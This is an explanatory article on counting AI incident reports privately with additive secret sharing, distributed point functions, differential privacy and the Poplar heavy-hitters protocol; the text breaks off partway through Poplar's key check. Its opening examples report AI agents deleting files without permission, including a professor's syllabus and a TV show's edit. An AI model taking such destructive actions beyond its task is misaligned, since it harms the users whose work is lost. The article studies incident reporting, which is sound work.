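# Counting AI incident reports without learning who sent them: function secret sharing and its limits

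## What is counted and what must stay hidden

Function secret sharing is a cryptographic technique for computing totals from private information that many people hold. Each person splits a contribution into pieces that look random and sends each piece to a different server. The servers can then compute a total together, but no server can read a contribution by itself. AI incident reporting means telling a developer, government agency or other body about events in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. Function secret sharing suits these reports because a body that wants to know how often something goes wrong usually doesn't need the names of the people it happened to, and those people often have reasons not to give them.

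File deletion is a convenient example. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned that Anthropic's AI assistant Claude had deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus after being asked to renumber pages. The files were later restored through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026). Some weeks earlier, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a coding agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out programming tasks by itself) that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

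Baude's case is public because he told it under his own name. Suppose a government safety institute wants to know how many users saw an agent delete files without permission last month, and whether that number rose after a new model came out. The institute can't learn this from news stories, which cover only people who were willing to talk and whose losses were newsworthy. It needs a count of the users but doesn't need their names.

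Counting incidents requires deciding what to count. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. They note that the field had no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Baude's deletion is a borderline case because he got his files back. The choice of what to include greatly affects the numbers. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A count therefore starts from an agreed list of incident types, with a rule for doubtful cases. Each entry on the list, such as "agent deleted files without permission", is an incident code. In the simplest design, a report is just the number 1 placed against one code.

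### Who reports, and why they may want to stay unknown

The reporter can be a user who watched the deletion happen. That user may have been running the agent against an employer's rules or on a client's material, and a named report would reveal this. The reporter can also be software on the user's device that detects the deletion and sends a report automatically. The owner does not decide whether to send each report, so its privacy depends entirely on how the software works. Employees of the company that built or deployed the agent are more exposed, because they may lose their jobs for reporting. Wei and Heim find anonymity most useful where individuals fear reprisal, and for outsiders who had no responsibility for the incident.

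Companies may also report incidents, and they worry about reputation and liability. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) mentions the damage of being associated with unsafe agents. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes a collective action problem: a developer that discloses its own incidents looks worse than competitors that keep quiet, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Legal exposure seems to matter at least as much. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would have been more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. These are stated intentions from a different field, but it is unsurprising that legal protection would encourage reporting.

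Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot count incidents itself, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machine, where the developer never sees what happens. They argue for reporting along the whole supply chain, which brings in many more kinds of reporter, and add that New York's new AI law gives some of those actors a reason to avoid reporting.

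### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

Wei and Heim's framework for reporting systems has seven dimensions, one of which is the anonymity of reporters. The full 2025 version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines open, confidential and anonymous systems. In an open system, everyone who receives the incident information also learns who reported it. In a confidential system, only some trusted actors know the reporter's identity, and in an anonymous system, only the reporter does. Of the 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim coded, 21 did not discuss reporter anonymity.

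Proposals for anonymous reporting often offer only confidentiality. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes letting contributors reveal their identity to the reporting body's staff and nobody else. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* suggests "anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party", but that third party would do the anonymizing, so it could read the names before removing them.

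Confidential reporting can work very well. The standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. NASA cannot punish airlines, it de-identifies the reports, and the system has received over two million of them since 1975. However, a railway version that NASA also runs attracted only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies, some of which later left because they considered it ineffective. Having NASA hold the reports was evidently not enough, and better cryptography would not have been enough either. But cryptography can remove the need to trust a single organisation with the reports, which matters most where no organisation is trusted the way pilots trust NASA.

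A count is *non-attributable* if neither the body that receives the totals, nor any single server, nor a reader of the published figures can link a particular reporter to an incident or to the act of reporting one. This differs slightly from Wei and Heim's anonymous category. The definition allows a server to identify who sent a message, as long as it cannot determine whether that message reports anything. A report without a name can still fail the test if its contents identify the sender.

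### Splitting a number into shares

Such a count involves three kinds of party. The reporter holds the information. The aggregators are two or more servers, ideally run by separate organisations, that receive pieces of reports and add them up. The collector, here the safety institute, receives the final totals. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for internet protocols of this type, uses the same arrangement, with "client" as the term for the reporter.

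The underlying method is additive secret sharing. To split a number *x* between two aggregators, the reporter picks a random number *r* and sends one share, *r*, to one aggregator and the other share, *x* − *r*, to the other. All arithmetic is done modulo a fixed number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. For example, if the modulus is 100, *x* is 1 and *r* is 37, the second share is 1 − 37 = −36, which becomes 64 after adding 100.

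Suppose Ana and Chloe each saw an agent delete files last month, but Ben did not. Ana and Chloe each split the number 1, and Ben splits the number 0.

| | Value | Random share, to aggregator 1 | Remaining share, to aggregator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Ben | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Aggregator 1 adds up its column and gets 124, which is 24 modulo 100. Aggregator 2 gets 178, which is 78 modulo 100. Each passes only its sum to the collector, who adds 24 and 78 to get 102, or 2 modulo 100. This is the right answer whatever random numbers the reporters choose, because each random number is added once in the first column and subtracted once in the second.

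An aggregator learns nothing about a value from a single share. Aggregator 2, for example, holds 64 from Ana, so her random number must have been 37 if her value was 1 and 36 if it was 0. She was equally likely to pick either number, so the 64 is no evidence for one value over the other. The same is true of every possible share, however much computing power the aggregator has. With more than two aggregators, anyone who holds all of the shares but one still learns nothing about the value.

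The modulus must be larger than any possible total, since with a modulus of 100, a hundred real incidents would show up as zero. To cover a list of incident codes, a reporter makes a row of numbers, with a 1 at the right code and 0 everywhere else, and splits each entry into shares separately. This becomes wasteful for very long lists, so function secret sharing replaces the row with short keys from which the aggregators can compute their own shares. A single dishonest reporter could add fifty incidents to the total, because shares of 50 look exactly like shares of 1. Barnes and colleagues therefore specify schemes in which the aggregators jointly check that a hidden value is within the allowed range and discard the report if it is not. These checks cannot detect a correctly formed report of a deletion that never happened.

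Everything above rests on *non-collusion*, the assumption that at least one aggregator does not pool its shares with the others. If the two aggregators combine their shares from Ana, they can add 37 and 64 and recover her answer. Mathematics cannot guarantee non-collusion because it depends on the organisations that run the aggregators, and a merger or a court order served on both could undo it. Still, the assumption requires less trust than it may seem to, because Barnes and colleagues allow the collector to act as one of the aggregators. The institute could run one server and a privacy charity the other, so reporters would have to trust only the charity.

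### Four things that can leak

Additive secret sharing by itself hides only what Ana reported. The fact that she sent a report at all, the published total, and any text sent with the report can still give her away.

The aggregators must not learn who had an incident to report, so in the example Ben had to take part even though he had none. If only people with an incident had sent messages, each aggregator could have identified them from its list of incoming connections, without opening any shares. Ben sent a null report, which adds zero to the count and which an aggregator cannot distinguish from a real one. If every user's device sends one message a week regardless, the connection reveals only that the person uses the software. The alternative is to send reports through an intermediary that conceals where they came from. Barnes and colleagues allow clients to be anonymous in this way, but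 leave message delivery to whatever protocol surrounds their scheme.

How much protection this gives depends on the *anonymity set*, the group within which a reporter cannot be singled out. If every user of a popular assistant sent a weekly message, the set could number in the millions, but it can also be tiny. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. If a safety body collected reports from that production alone, the anonymity set would be the crew members who knew about the server, and splitting their reports into shares would not enlarge it.

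Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the published total can reveal individual reports, because it is meant to be readable. Barnes and colleagues give the extreme case of a batch with a single report, where the total is the report. In the three-person example, Ben knows that he contributed 0, so when the institute publishes a total of 2, he can conclude that Ana and Chloe both had an incident. An attacker can create Ben's situation deliberately. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many reporters. Someone who knows the rules for publishing aggregates could submit crafted reports, compare them with the published figures, and infer details of a competitor's incident.

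The usual answer is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to a result so that one person's data can change it only within a set bound. Take any two collections of reports that differ in one person's data. A publishing method is differentially private with parameter epsilon (ε) if, for every set of possible outcomes *S*,

P(outcome in *S* with one collection) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in *S* with the other).

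With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. So if the published number has a 20% chance of exceeding some level without Ana's report, it has at most about a 22% chance with her report. The bound holds even if the attacker is Ben, who knows what he sent, or someone who knows every report except Ana's. A smaller ε gives more protection but a less accurate count.

The noise can be added by each reporter before sending or once during aggregation. If reporters add it, each must add enough to protect their report from the collector on its own, and the errors add up across many reporters. Adding it once during aggregation gives similar protection with much less noise. This is why Barnes and colleagues expect a complete system to need both secret sharing, to protect the reports during the calculation, and differential privacy, to limit what the result discloses.

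Attached text is the hardest of the four. Individual numbers can stay hidden because their sum is useful on its own, but adding two written accounts together produces nothing readable. Someone eventually has to read each report, and its words may identify the writer. A sentence such as "It was renumbering the pages of my constitutional law syllabus" contains no name but would still leave few candidates. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incident forms commonly ask for a timeline, the systems involved and the people affected, any of which can help identify the writer. An agent's records reveal even more. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes the full message history between agent and user, the model's reasoning, the tools the agent used and the identity under which it made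 each tool call.

For standardized reports, the same group recommends leaving out narrative text and using categories broad enough that each collects enough reports. They acknowledge that categories that are too broad lump different failures together, while those that are too narrow either point to individuals or have counts too small to distinguish from the noise. They also separate the evidence that someone should log from the part that a report should disclose, and consider it an open question where to draw that line. A safety institute that had reports disclose only the incident code would learn how many agents deleted files last month, but would have to ask for the logs to find out why.

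## Distributed point functions: two short keys that mark one entry in a long table

A row of numbers with a 1 at the right incident code works well as a report when the list of codes is short. With 50 codes and 64-bit numbers, a share of the row takes 400 bytes. The row gets long when the safety institute wants to know more than the code. If it has 64 codes and also asks which of 64 model versions was running, it needs a table of 4,096 entries, one for each combination. Adding which of 256 tools the agent was using brings the table to 1,048,576 entries.

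Each share is as long as its table, which means 32 kilobytes in the smaller case and 8.4 megabytes in the larger, even though all but one of the table's entries are zero. Null reports add to the total because they have to be just as long. The reporter could avoid sending nearly all of this data by sending only the position of the 1, but that would reveal the code. The reporter instead needs two short messages, one for each aggregator, from which each aggregator can compute its own full-length share.

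### Point functions and keys

A *point function* is zero everywhere except at one chosen input. In symbols, f_{α,β}(x) is β if x = α and 0 for every other x. In an ordinary report, α is the position of the incident code in the table and β is 1. The row of numbers lists this function's values.

*Distributed Point Functions and Their Applications* (Gilboa and Ishai, 2014) introduced the *distributed point function* (DPF), a way to split such a function into two short keys. One of the paper's main applications was private information retrieval, in which a user fetches a database entry without revealing which one. Counting uses DPFs to write to a table instead of reading from one.

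A DPF consists of two algorithms. The reporter runs Gen, which takes α and β and produces the keys k₁ and k₂, one for each aggregator. An aggregator runs Eval, which takes its key and a position x and produces a share of the entry at x. The algorithms have to meet two conditions:

- **Correctness.** For every position x, Eval(1, k₁, x) + Eval(2, k₂, x) = f_{α,β}(x). The two shares add up to β at the chosen position and to zero at all the others.
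- **Secrecy.** For each aggregator *i* there is an efficient program Sim that knows only the size of the table and the range of allowed values, and whose output no efficient test can distinguish from a real key *kᵢ*. Whatever an aggregator could work out from its key, it could have worked out from a fake key made without knowing α or β.

Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai (2015), in *Function Secret Sharing*, extended the idea from point functions to other families of functions and from two parties to any number. In *function secret sharing* (FSS), Gen splits a function f into keys k₁, …, k_m such that

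f(x) = Eval(1, k₁, x) + … + Eval(m, k_m, x) for every x,

while any incomplete set of the keys hides f. They define hiding through a game. An attacker names two functions with the same inputs and outputs, a coin toss decides which of them Gen splits, and the attacker receives some of the keys, though not all, and guesses. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker guesses right with a probability noticeably above one half. "Noticeably" depends on a security parameter λ, which in practice is the length of a random seed, usually 128 bits.

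A DPF is FSS for point functions, the only kind of FSS that a simple count needs. With FSS for interval functions, a reporter who knows only roughly when the files disappeared could mark every hour in the window. Boyle's *Recent Advances in Function & Homomorphic Secret Sharing* gives a key length of 2n(λ+3) bits for an interval in a table of 2ⁿ entries, about twice that of a DPF. Arbitrary functions are also possible but need much heavier public-key cryptography.

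Splitting every entry of the table separately already meets both conditions, so the only difficulty is making the keys short. Boyle and colleagues point out that if the keys must hide the function perfectly, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, they can't be shorter than shares of the whole table. Short keys therefore have to rely on a problem that is too hard for real computers to solve.

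### Two trees that differ along one path

That problem is breaking a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. The same seed always gives the same string, but the string looks random to anyone who does not know the seed. The generator in a DPF turns one seed into two new seeds and two extra bits. An aggregator can grow a binary tree from a single seed by applying the generator again to each new seed. After n levels the tree has 2ⁿ leaves, one for each entry in the table.

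If both aggregators start from the same seed, they grow identical trees. When one of them negates its leaves, all the leaves cancel and the table contains only zeros. Starting from different seeds produces unrelated trees and a table full of random numbers. A DPF needs two trees that differ on the path from the root to leaf α and agree everywhere else.

The standard construction is in *Function Secret Sharing: Improvements and Extensions* (Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, 2020). Each node of a tree carries a seed and a single *control bit*. The construction maintains the following rule at every level:

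- At a node off the path, both aggregators hold the same seed and the same control bit.
- At a node on the path, their seeds are unrelated and their control bits differ, so exactly one of them holds a 1.

At the root, the reporter picks two independent seeds and sets the control bits to 0 and 1. Off the path, the two aggregators' labels stay identical, since identical labels produce identical children. Nodes on the path are harder to handle because one child of each is off the path. If the path goes right, the left child's two seeds must become equal. But the parent's two seeds were unrelated, so the generator has given the aggregators unrelated seeds for both children.

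The reporter can fix this because it knows both root seeds and can compute everything the aggregators will see along the path. It includes a *correction word* for each level in both keys. At each node, an aggregator applies the correction to the node's children if its own control bit there is 1, and otherwise does nothing. On the path, only one aggregator applies it, which changes the difference between the two trees by the amount needed. Off the path, both aggregators apply it or neither does, so their labels stay equal. The aggregators can therefore follow the same rule at every node without knowing which nodes are on the path.

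The correction word contains a seed correction and two bit corrections. Write ⊕ for XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Let αᵢ be the *i*th binary digit of α, with 0 meaning that the path turns left and 1 that it turns right. If "lose" is the child that the path does not take, the reporter computes

seed correction = s₁(lose) ⊕ s₂(lose)

left bit correction = t₁(left) ⊕ t₂(left) ⊕ αᵢ ⊕ 1

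right bit correction = t₁(right) ⊕ t₂(right) ⊕ αᵢ

where s₁ and t₁ are the seeds and bits that the generator gives aggregator 1, and s₂ and t₂ are those of aggregator 2. When one aggregator XORs the seed correction into its copy of the losing child, the two seeds become equal. The bit corrections make the control bits differ at the child on the path and agree at the other one.

The same seed correction also goes into the child that stays on the path. This is harmless because that child only needs its two seeds to be unrelated, and they remain so after the correction. The 2015 version of the tree constrained these values more than necessary and needed two correction words per level. Dropping that constraint and reusing one correction for both children made the keys about four times shorter.

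At the last level, each aggregator converts its leaf seeds into numbers. A single final correction sets the value of the marked entry. Each aggregator adds this correction at every leaf where its control bit is 1, and aggregator 2 then negates all its results.

### Eight codes by hand

Suppose a table has eight incident codes, numbered 0 to 7, and Ana reports code 5, "agent deleted files without permission". In binary 5 is 101, so her path goes right, left, right. To keep the arithmetic readable, this example uses two-digit seeds and replaces XOR on seeds with addition modulo 100. The seed correction is then the losing seed of the aggregator whose control bit is 0, minus the losing seed of the aggregator whose control bit is 1. The generator is a made-up lookup table.

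| Seed | Left child (seed, bit) | Right child (seed, bit) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 14, 1 | 69, 0 |
| 82 | 53, 1 | 20, 0 |
| 69 | 45, 1 | 08, 0 |
| 81 | 72, 0 | 96, 1 |
| 14 | 31, 0 | 77, 0 |
| 45 | 66, 1 | 23, 1 |
| 84 | 91, 0 | 58, 0 |
| 43 | 05, 1 | 62, 0 |
| 89 | 17, 1 | 34, 1 |
| 08 | 73, 0 | 26, 1 |

Ana gives aggregator 1 the root seed 37 with control bit 0, and aggregator 2 the root seed 82 with control bit 1.

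At level 1 the path turns right, so the aggregators' seeds for the left child must match, but they are 14 and 53. Aggregator 2 has the control bit, so the seed correction is 14 − 53 = −39, or 61 modulo 100. Aggregator 2 adds 61 to both of its new seeds and gets 14 on the left, which now matches, and 81 on the right. The left control bits already match. The right control bits are both 0 and must differ, so the correction word also contains "flip right". On the path, aggregator 1 now holds seed 69 with bit 0, and aggregator 2 holds seed 81 with bit 1.

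At level 2 the path turns left, so the right child, with seeds 08 and 96, leaves the path. The correction is 8 − 96, which is 12 modulo 100, and another "flip right". After applying it, aggregator 2 has 84 on the left and 08 on the right. On the path, aggregator 1 now holds seed 45 with bit 1 and aggregator 2 holds seed 84 with bit 0, so the control bit of 1 has moved from aggregator 2 to aggregator 1. At the node that left the path at level 1, both aggregators hold seed 14 with bit 1, so each applies the level 2 correction there and gets 43 and 89.

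At level 3, the path turns right. The left seeds are 66 and 91. Aggregator 1 has the control bit, so the correction is 91 − 66 = 25, with "flip left". At leaf 5, aggregator 1 has 48 and bit 1, and aggregator 2 has 58 and bit 0.

The two results at leaf 5 should add up to 1. Aggregator 1 will compute 48 plus the final correction, and aggregator 2 will compute −58, so the final correction is 11.

Ana's key for aggregator 1 is the seed 37 followed by the corrections (61, flip right), (12, flip right), (25, flip left) and 11. Her key for aggregator 2 is the seed 82 followed by the same corrections. When the aggregators expand their keys, they get:

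| Code | Aggregator 1's leaf (seed, bit) | Aggregator 2's leaf (seed, bit) | Share 1 | Share 2 | Sum, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 05, 1 | 05, 1 | 16 | 84 | 0 |
| 1 | 62, 0 | 62, 0 | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| 2 | 42, 0 | 42, 0 | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| 3 | 59, 1 | 59, 1 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 91, 0 | 91, 0 | 91 | 09 | 0 |
| **5** | **48, 1** | **58, 0** | **59** | **42** | **1** |
| 6 | 73, 0 | 73, 0 | 73 | 27 | 0 |
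| 7 | 26, 1 | 26, 1 | 37 | 63 | 0 |

Each aggregator sees only its own leaves and shares, and neither column singles out code 5. If Ben had sent a null report with the same seeds and path, only the final correction would have changed, from 11 to 10. A DPF hides β as well as α, so a DPF with β = 0 can serve as a null report.

### Why one key reveals nothing useful

Aggregator 1 knows the first correction, 61, and can compute its own left seed, 14, and right seed, 69. If the path turns right, 61 is 14 minus aggregator 2's left seed. If the path turns left, 61 is 69 minus aggregator 2's right seed. Aggregator 1 doesn't know aggregator 2's seeds, and they look random, so 61 gives it no evidence of which way the path turns.

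Boyle and colleagues turn this into a proof that goes down the tree one level at a time. At each level, the other aggregator's generator produces four unknown pieces, two seeds and two bits. Three of them mask the correction word. The fourth, the seed that stays on the path, is unused and becomes the generator's input at the next level. The proof replaces the correction words with random strings one by one and shows that anyone who could detect a replacement could also break the generator. After the last replacement, the whole key is random and independent of α and β.

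The argument depends on the aggregator being unable to guess the other seed. In the toy example, it could find that seed by trying all 100 possibilities and checking which one leads to the published corrections. With 128-bit seeds, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. This guarantee is still weaker than the one full shares give. If someone broke the generator years later, an aggregator that had stored its keys could read them, which may matter to an employee whose report would still be damaging then.

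A DPF with two aggregators has to assume the existence of one-way functions, the basic ingredient of a generator. Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2022) note in *Information-Theoretic Distributed Point Functions* that a DPF can avoid this assumption only if most of the servers are honest, and they build a three-server version that does not need it.

DPFs also still need non-collusion, since two aggregators that pool their keys can expand both trees and read off the code and its value.

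### How long the keys are

A key contains one root seed of λ bits, n correction words of λ + 2 bits each, and a final correction as long as one table entry. For a table of 2ⁿ entries with values in a group G, Boyle and colleagues therefore arrive at

n(λ + 2) + λ + ⌈log₂|G|⌉ bits.

Taking λ = 128 and 64-bit counts, the formula gives these lengths:

| Entries in the table | n | One DPF key | One share of the full table |
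|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 582 bits (73 bytes) | 512 bits (64 bytes) |
| 4,096 | 12 | 1,752 bits (219 bytes) | 32,768 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 2,792 bits (349 bytes) | 8,388,608 bytes |

Doubling the table adds 130 bits to the key. For 4,096 entries, the key is about 150 times shorter than a share of the table, and for a million entries, it is about 24,000 times shorter. Real keys are close to the length the formula gives. *Streaming Function Secret Sharing and Its Applications*, by Song, Bai and colleagues, reports a measured size of about 600 bytes per key for a table of 2³² entries with 32-bit values, where the formula gives 540.

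The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of DPFs. A reporter who shares the full table can replace one of the two shares with a short seed that the aggregator expands, so only one share has to be sent at full length. For 4,096 entries, that share is about 75 times the size of the two DPF keys combined. But the correction words are the same in both keys and don't need to be secret, so the DPF message could be shortened too.

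For eight codes, the key is longer than the table. Even for 50 codes, a DPF saves only a few hundred bytes per aggregator, which hardly justifies the added complexity. A safety institute that wants only monthly totals for a short list of incident codes can use ordinary secret sharing, as the production system Prio does. DPFs become useful when the institute wants to break its counts down by version, tool, country and so on, or when the list of possible entries is too long to write out.

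### From keys to a histogram

In 2015, Boyle and colleagues considered how to collect statistics on the websites people visit on their phones without learning who visited which. Two servers each hold a share of an array of counters. When a server receives a key, it evaluates the key at every address and adds the results to its share. The method is the same with incident codes in place of web addresses.

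For each entry x, aggregator *i* adds up Eval(i, kᵢ, x) over the keys of all reporters. The aggregators do not need to communicate with each other to do this. The collector then adds their two totals. Because each pair of keys contributes β at its own position and zero elsewhere, the result at x is the number of reports with that code. If Ana and Chloe mark code 5 and Ben sends a null report, the collector gets 2 at code 5 and 0 at the other seven codes.

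The short keys reduce the length of reporters' messages but require more computation from the aggregators. Evaluating each entry separately takes n generator calls per entry, because every evaluation starts again from the root. Boyle and colleagues avoid this by walking through the tree once and keeping the intermediate seeds, which takes about one call per entry. *PREAMBLE* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured time of about 66 nanoseconds per generator call on an Apple M2 laptop. At that speed, the generator calls for one report take 0.27 milliseconds with 4,096 entries and 69 milliseconds with a million entries.

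For a million reporters, this means each aggregator needs about four and a half minutes on a single processor for the smaller table and about 19 hours for the larger one. The keys are independent, so the work is easy to divide between machines. For the larger table, each aggregator receives 349 megabytes of keys instead of 8.4 terabytes of full shares. This is probably a good trade for most operators, and certainly for people who report from a phone.

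The aggregators can also evaluate the keys at selected entries only. Each entry takes just n generator calls, and reporters don't need to know which entries the aggregators evaluate. The aggregators can therefore search a huge table by prefix, as Poplar does, without expanding the whole table.

As with ordinary shares, a dishonest reporter can inflate a count, here by choosing a large β. The reporter can just as easily send two unrelated keys. Their trees differ everywhere, which adds a random number to every entry of the table, so a single message ruins the entire histogram. Boyle and colleagues therefore also provide protocols that let the aggregators check that a pair of keys encodes an allowed function without learning which one. A counting system that accepts reports from the public needs such a check.

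### More than two aggregators

Two colluding aggregators can read everything. Adding more aggregators could reduce this risk, but it makes the scheme much less efficient. The tree relies on there being exactly two parties, because two equal labels cancel when one is subtracted from the other. With three or more parties, the labels have no such simple relationship.

The keys in the multi-party scheme that Boyle and colleagues proposed in 2015 grow with the square root of the table size N instead of its logarithm. *DDH-based schemes for multi-party Function Secret Sharing* (Damie, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the entries are counts, the keys also contain a factor of q^((p−1)/2), where p is the number of parties and q is the modulus of the counts. For five parties, a million entries and a modulus of only 12 bits, a key would take about 10¹⁸ bits, while a plain share of the same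 table would take 12 million bits.

Their own scheme reduces the growth to the cube root of N without this factor. It arranges the table as a grid with N^(2/3) rows and N^(1/3) columns, uses an existing multi-party DPF to pick the row, and hides the column with a pair of "correction points" for each column. Hiding the column relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption (DDH), a standard assumption about certain algebraic groups. In their benchmarks, the keys were three times smaller than those of the best practical alternatives for a million entries and ten times smaller for a billion. They found that sharing the full table was most efficient below about 100 entries.

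The scheme stores a count as an exponent, so decoding the total requires solving a discrete logarithm. This is feasible only for fairly small totals. Damie and colleagues give a million as an example of a workable bound, which is enough for most incident codes.

The more serious problem is that the scheme requires an honest majority. With three aggregators it tolerates one dishonest aggregator, the same number as with two. It may even be less safe, because three different pairs could collude instead of one. To withstand two colluding aggregators, the institute would have to find five independent organisations to run aggregators.

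Some schemes stay secure as long as at least one aggregator is honest. The practical ones have keys that grow with the square root of N, so a table of a million entries needs on the order of a thousand group elements per key, or tens of kilobytes instead of 349 bytes. A 2025 scheme by Krips and Pullonen-Raudvere has logarithmic keys, but it depends on two new hardness assumptions. Damie and colleagues consider it an exciting theoretical advance that is not ready for use, because nobody yet knows which parameters would make it secure. For now, choosing two truly independent aggregators seems a better use of effort than adding a third.

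### Repeated reports and blocks of entries

Sending a new pair of keys with every report is wasteful if the same device reports every week and most of the content never changes. In Song and colleagues' *streaming function secret sharing*, the reporter instead sends one pair of keys at the start, which fixes the position α. Each later report is a short encrypted number *m*, and the aggregators can compute shares of *m* at position α and of zero everywhere else, again without communicating with each other.

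The reporter hides a random value *r* at position α along with the 1. It encrypts its *j*th message by subtracting and adding masks derived from the aggregators' shares of *r* and the counter *j*. When the aggregators evaluate their keys at α, they recover the same shares and can remove the masks. At any other position, their two shares add up to zero, so the masks they compute cancel.

For 100 data streams averaging 10,000 messages each, this reduced total communication from 569.34 to 13.28 megabytes. With 32-bit values, each message after the first is only 4 bytes long, so a device could register its model version once and then send 0 in an ordinary week and 1 in a week when the agent deleted files.

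However, it could not reuse the keys for a different incident code the next week, because α is fixed. The aggregators must also match each message to the right stored key, so they learn which messages come from the same device. This is acceptable where every device reports weekly under a known address, but it would undermine a system that relies on hiding where messages come from. Song and colleagues also assume that reporters follow the protocol, and leave checks against malicious reporters to future work.

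PREAMBLE, which comes mostly from researchers at Apple, handles reports that fill several neighbouring entries. It divides the table into blocks and lets a report contain non-zero values in at most *k* of them. When *k* is 1, the tree stops at the block instead of continuing to the individual entry, and the generator expands the last seed to cover the whole block. Each incident code could then have its own block, with entries for the number of files lost, the hours of work lost and whether a backup existed, and a single key would update all of them.

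Blocks also save time when a report marks only one entry. A generator call takes 66 nanoseconds, 62 to set up a new seed and 4 to produce output, so it is much faster to produce more output from one seed than to keep setting up new ones. Asi and colleagues estimate that blocks of 64 entries reduce the aggregators' generator time to about a sixteenth of what blocks of two require. Larger blocks need a longer key, because the final correction has to cover the whole block. For a million entries and 64-bit counts, the key grows from 349 to about 750 bytes, which most reporters would not notice.

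PREAMBLE reduces each message from 64 megabytes to about one for vectors with eight million entries, the kind that phones send when they jointly train a model. Each phone sends a random selection of blocks, scaled up to compensate for the rest. Averaged over 100,000 phones, this increases the noise by only about 10%. The technique is less relevant to incident reports. A report is already nearly all zeros, so sampling would save little, and if only three people had seen a particular failure, it could easily drop all three reports.

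## Poplar and Mastic: finding incident types that nobody listed in advance

A table of incident codes can count only the failures that somebody anticipated. If agents start doing something new, such as switching off a user's backups before moving files, the reports go under "other". The safety institute then sees the "other" count grow and has to guess why.

A report could carry a string of bits instead of a code. Software on the user's device might build the string from the name of the tool the agent was using and the error that followed. The keys would stay short, since a distributed point function (DPF) for a 256-bit string needs only about 4 kilobytes. But the table would have 2²⁵⁶ entries, far more than the aggregators could expand.

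*Lightweight Techniques for Private Heavy Hitters* (Boneh, Boyle and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol called Poplar that finds the popular strings without expanding the table. Its example is a browser company that wants to know which web addresses crash its browser, but each crash report reveals an address the user was visiting. A string is a *heavy hitter* if the number of reporters who hold it reaches a set threshold. The aggregators should learn the heavy hitters and as little as possible about all other strings.

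### Searching by prefix

If only one reporter's string begins with 00, no string beginning with 00 can belong to more than one reporter. So aggregators that can count the strings that begin with any given prefix can start with the prefixes 0 and 1, drop those with too few strings, extend the others by one bit and count again.

Suppose ten reporters each hold a four-bit string. The first two bits stand for the agent's tool and the last two for the error. Five reporters hold 0110, two hold 1000, and the other three hold 0011, 1001 and 1101, one each. The threshold is three.

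| Prefix length | Number of strings behind each prefix | Prefixes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0: 6; 1: 4 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 00: 1; 01: 5; 10: 3; 11: 1 | 01 and 10 |
| 3 | 010: 0; 011: 5; 100: 3; 101: 0 | 011 and 100 |
| 4 | 0110: 5; 0111: 0; 1000: 2; 1001: 1 | 0110 |

The search ends with 0110 and its count of five, although nobody had listed that string in advance. The saving is trivial for four-bit strings, where the aggregators checked 14 prefixes instead of 16 strings, but enormous for long ones. Among C reporters, at most C/t prefixes of any given length can reach a threshold of t. If the threshold is 0.1% of reporters, at most 1,000 prefixes survive at each length, and a search through 256-bit strings takes at most 256,000 counts.

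### Keys that work at every length

An ordinary DPF has a value only at the bottom of its tree, so the servers can't use it to answer questions about prefixes. A reporter could send a separate DPF for each prefix length, but Boneh and colleagues put those keys at 543 kilobytes for a 256-bit string. They introduce the *incremental DPF*, which has the value 1 at every node on the path to the reporter's string and 0 at every other node. It replaces the separate DPFs with a single key of 6.2 kilobytes.

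The ordinary tree already comes close to this, because at every level the two aggregators' seeds differ only at the node on the path. But each seed also has to generate the next level, and using it to mask a value as well would leak information about the seed. In an incremental DPF, the generator therefore first stretches each seed into two parts, one to mask the value at this level and one to continue down the tree. An extra correction at each level sets the value on the path to 1.

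The aggregators count a prefix the way they count a table entry. Each of the two adds up its shares from all reporters and publishes the sum. Each reporter sends one message to each aggregator and can then go offline.

### Checking that a key marks one path

A dishonest reporter could build keys that add 1,000 to a prefix or add 1 to many prefixes at once, so the aggregators test each pair of keys at every level before counting it.

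Let v₁, …, v_m be the values that one reporter's keys give to the m prefixes under consideration. Each aggregator has only shares of them. The aggregators agree on random numbers r₁, …, r_m, which the reporter could not have known when making the keys, and compute shares of two sums:

z = r₁v₁ + … + r_m v_m

z* = r₁²v₁ + … + r_m²v_m

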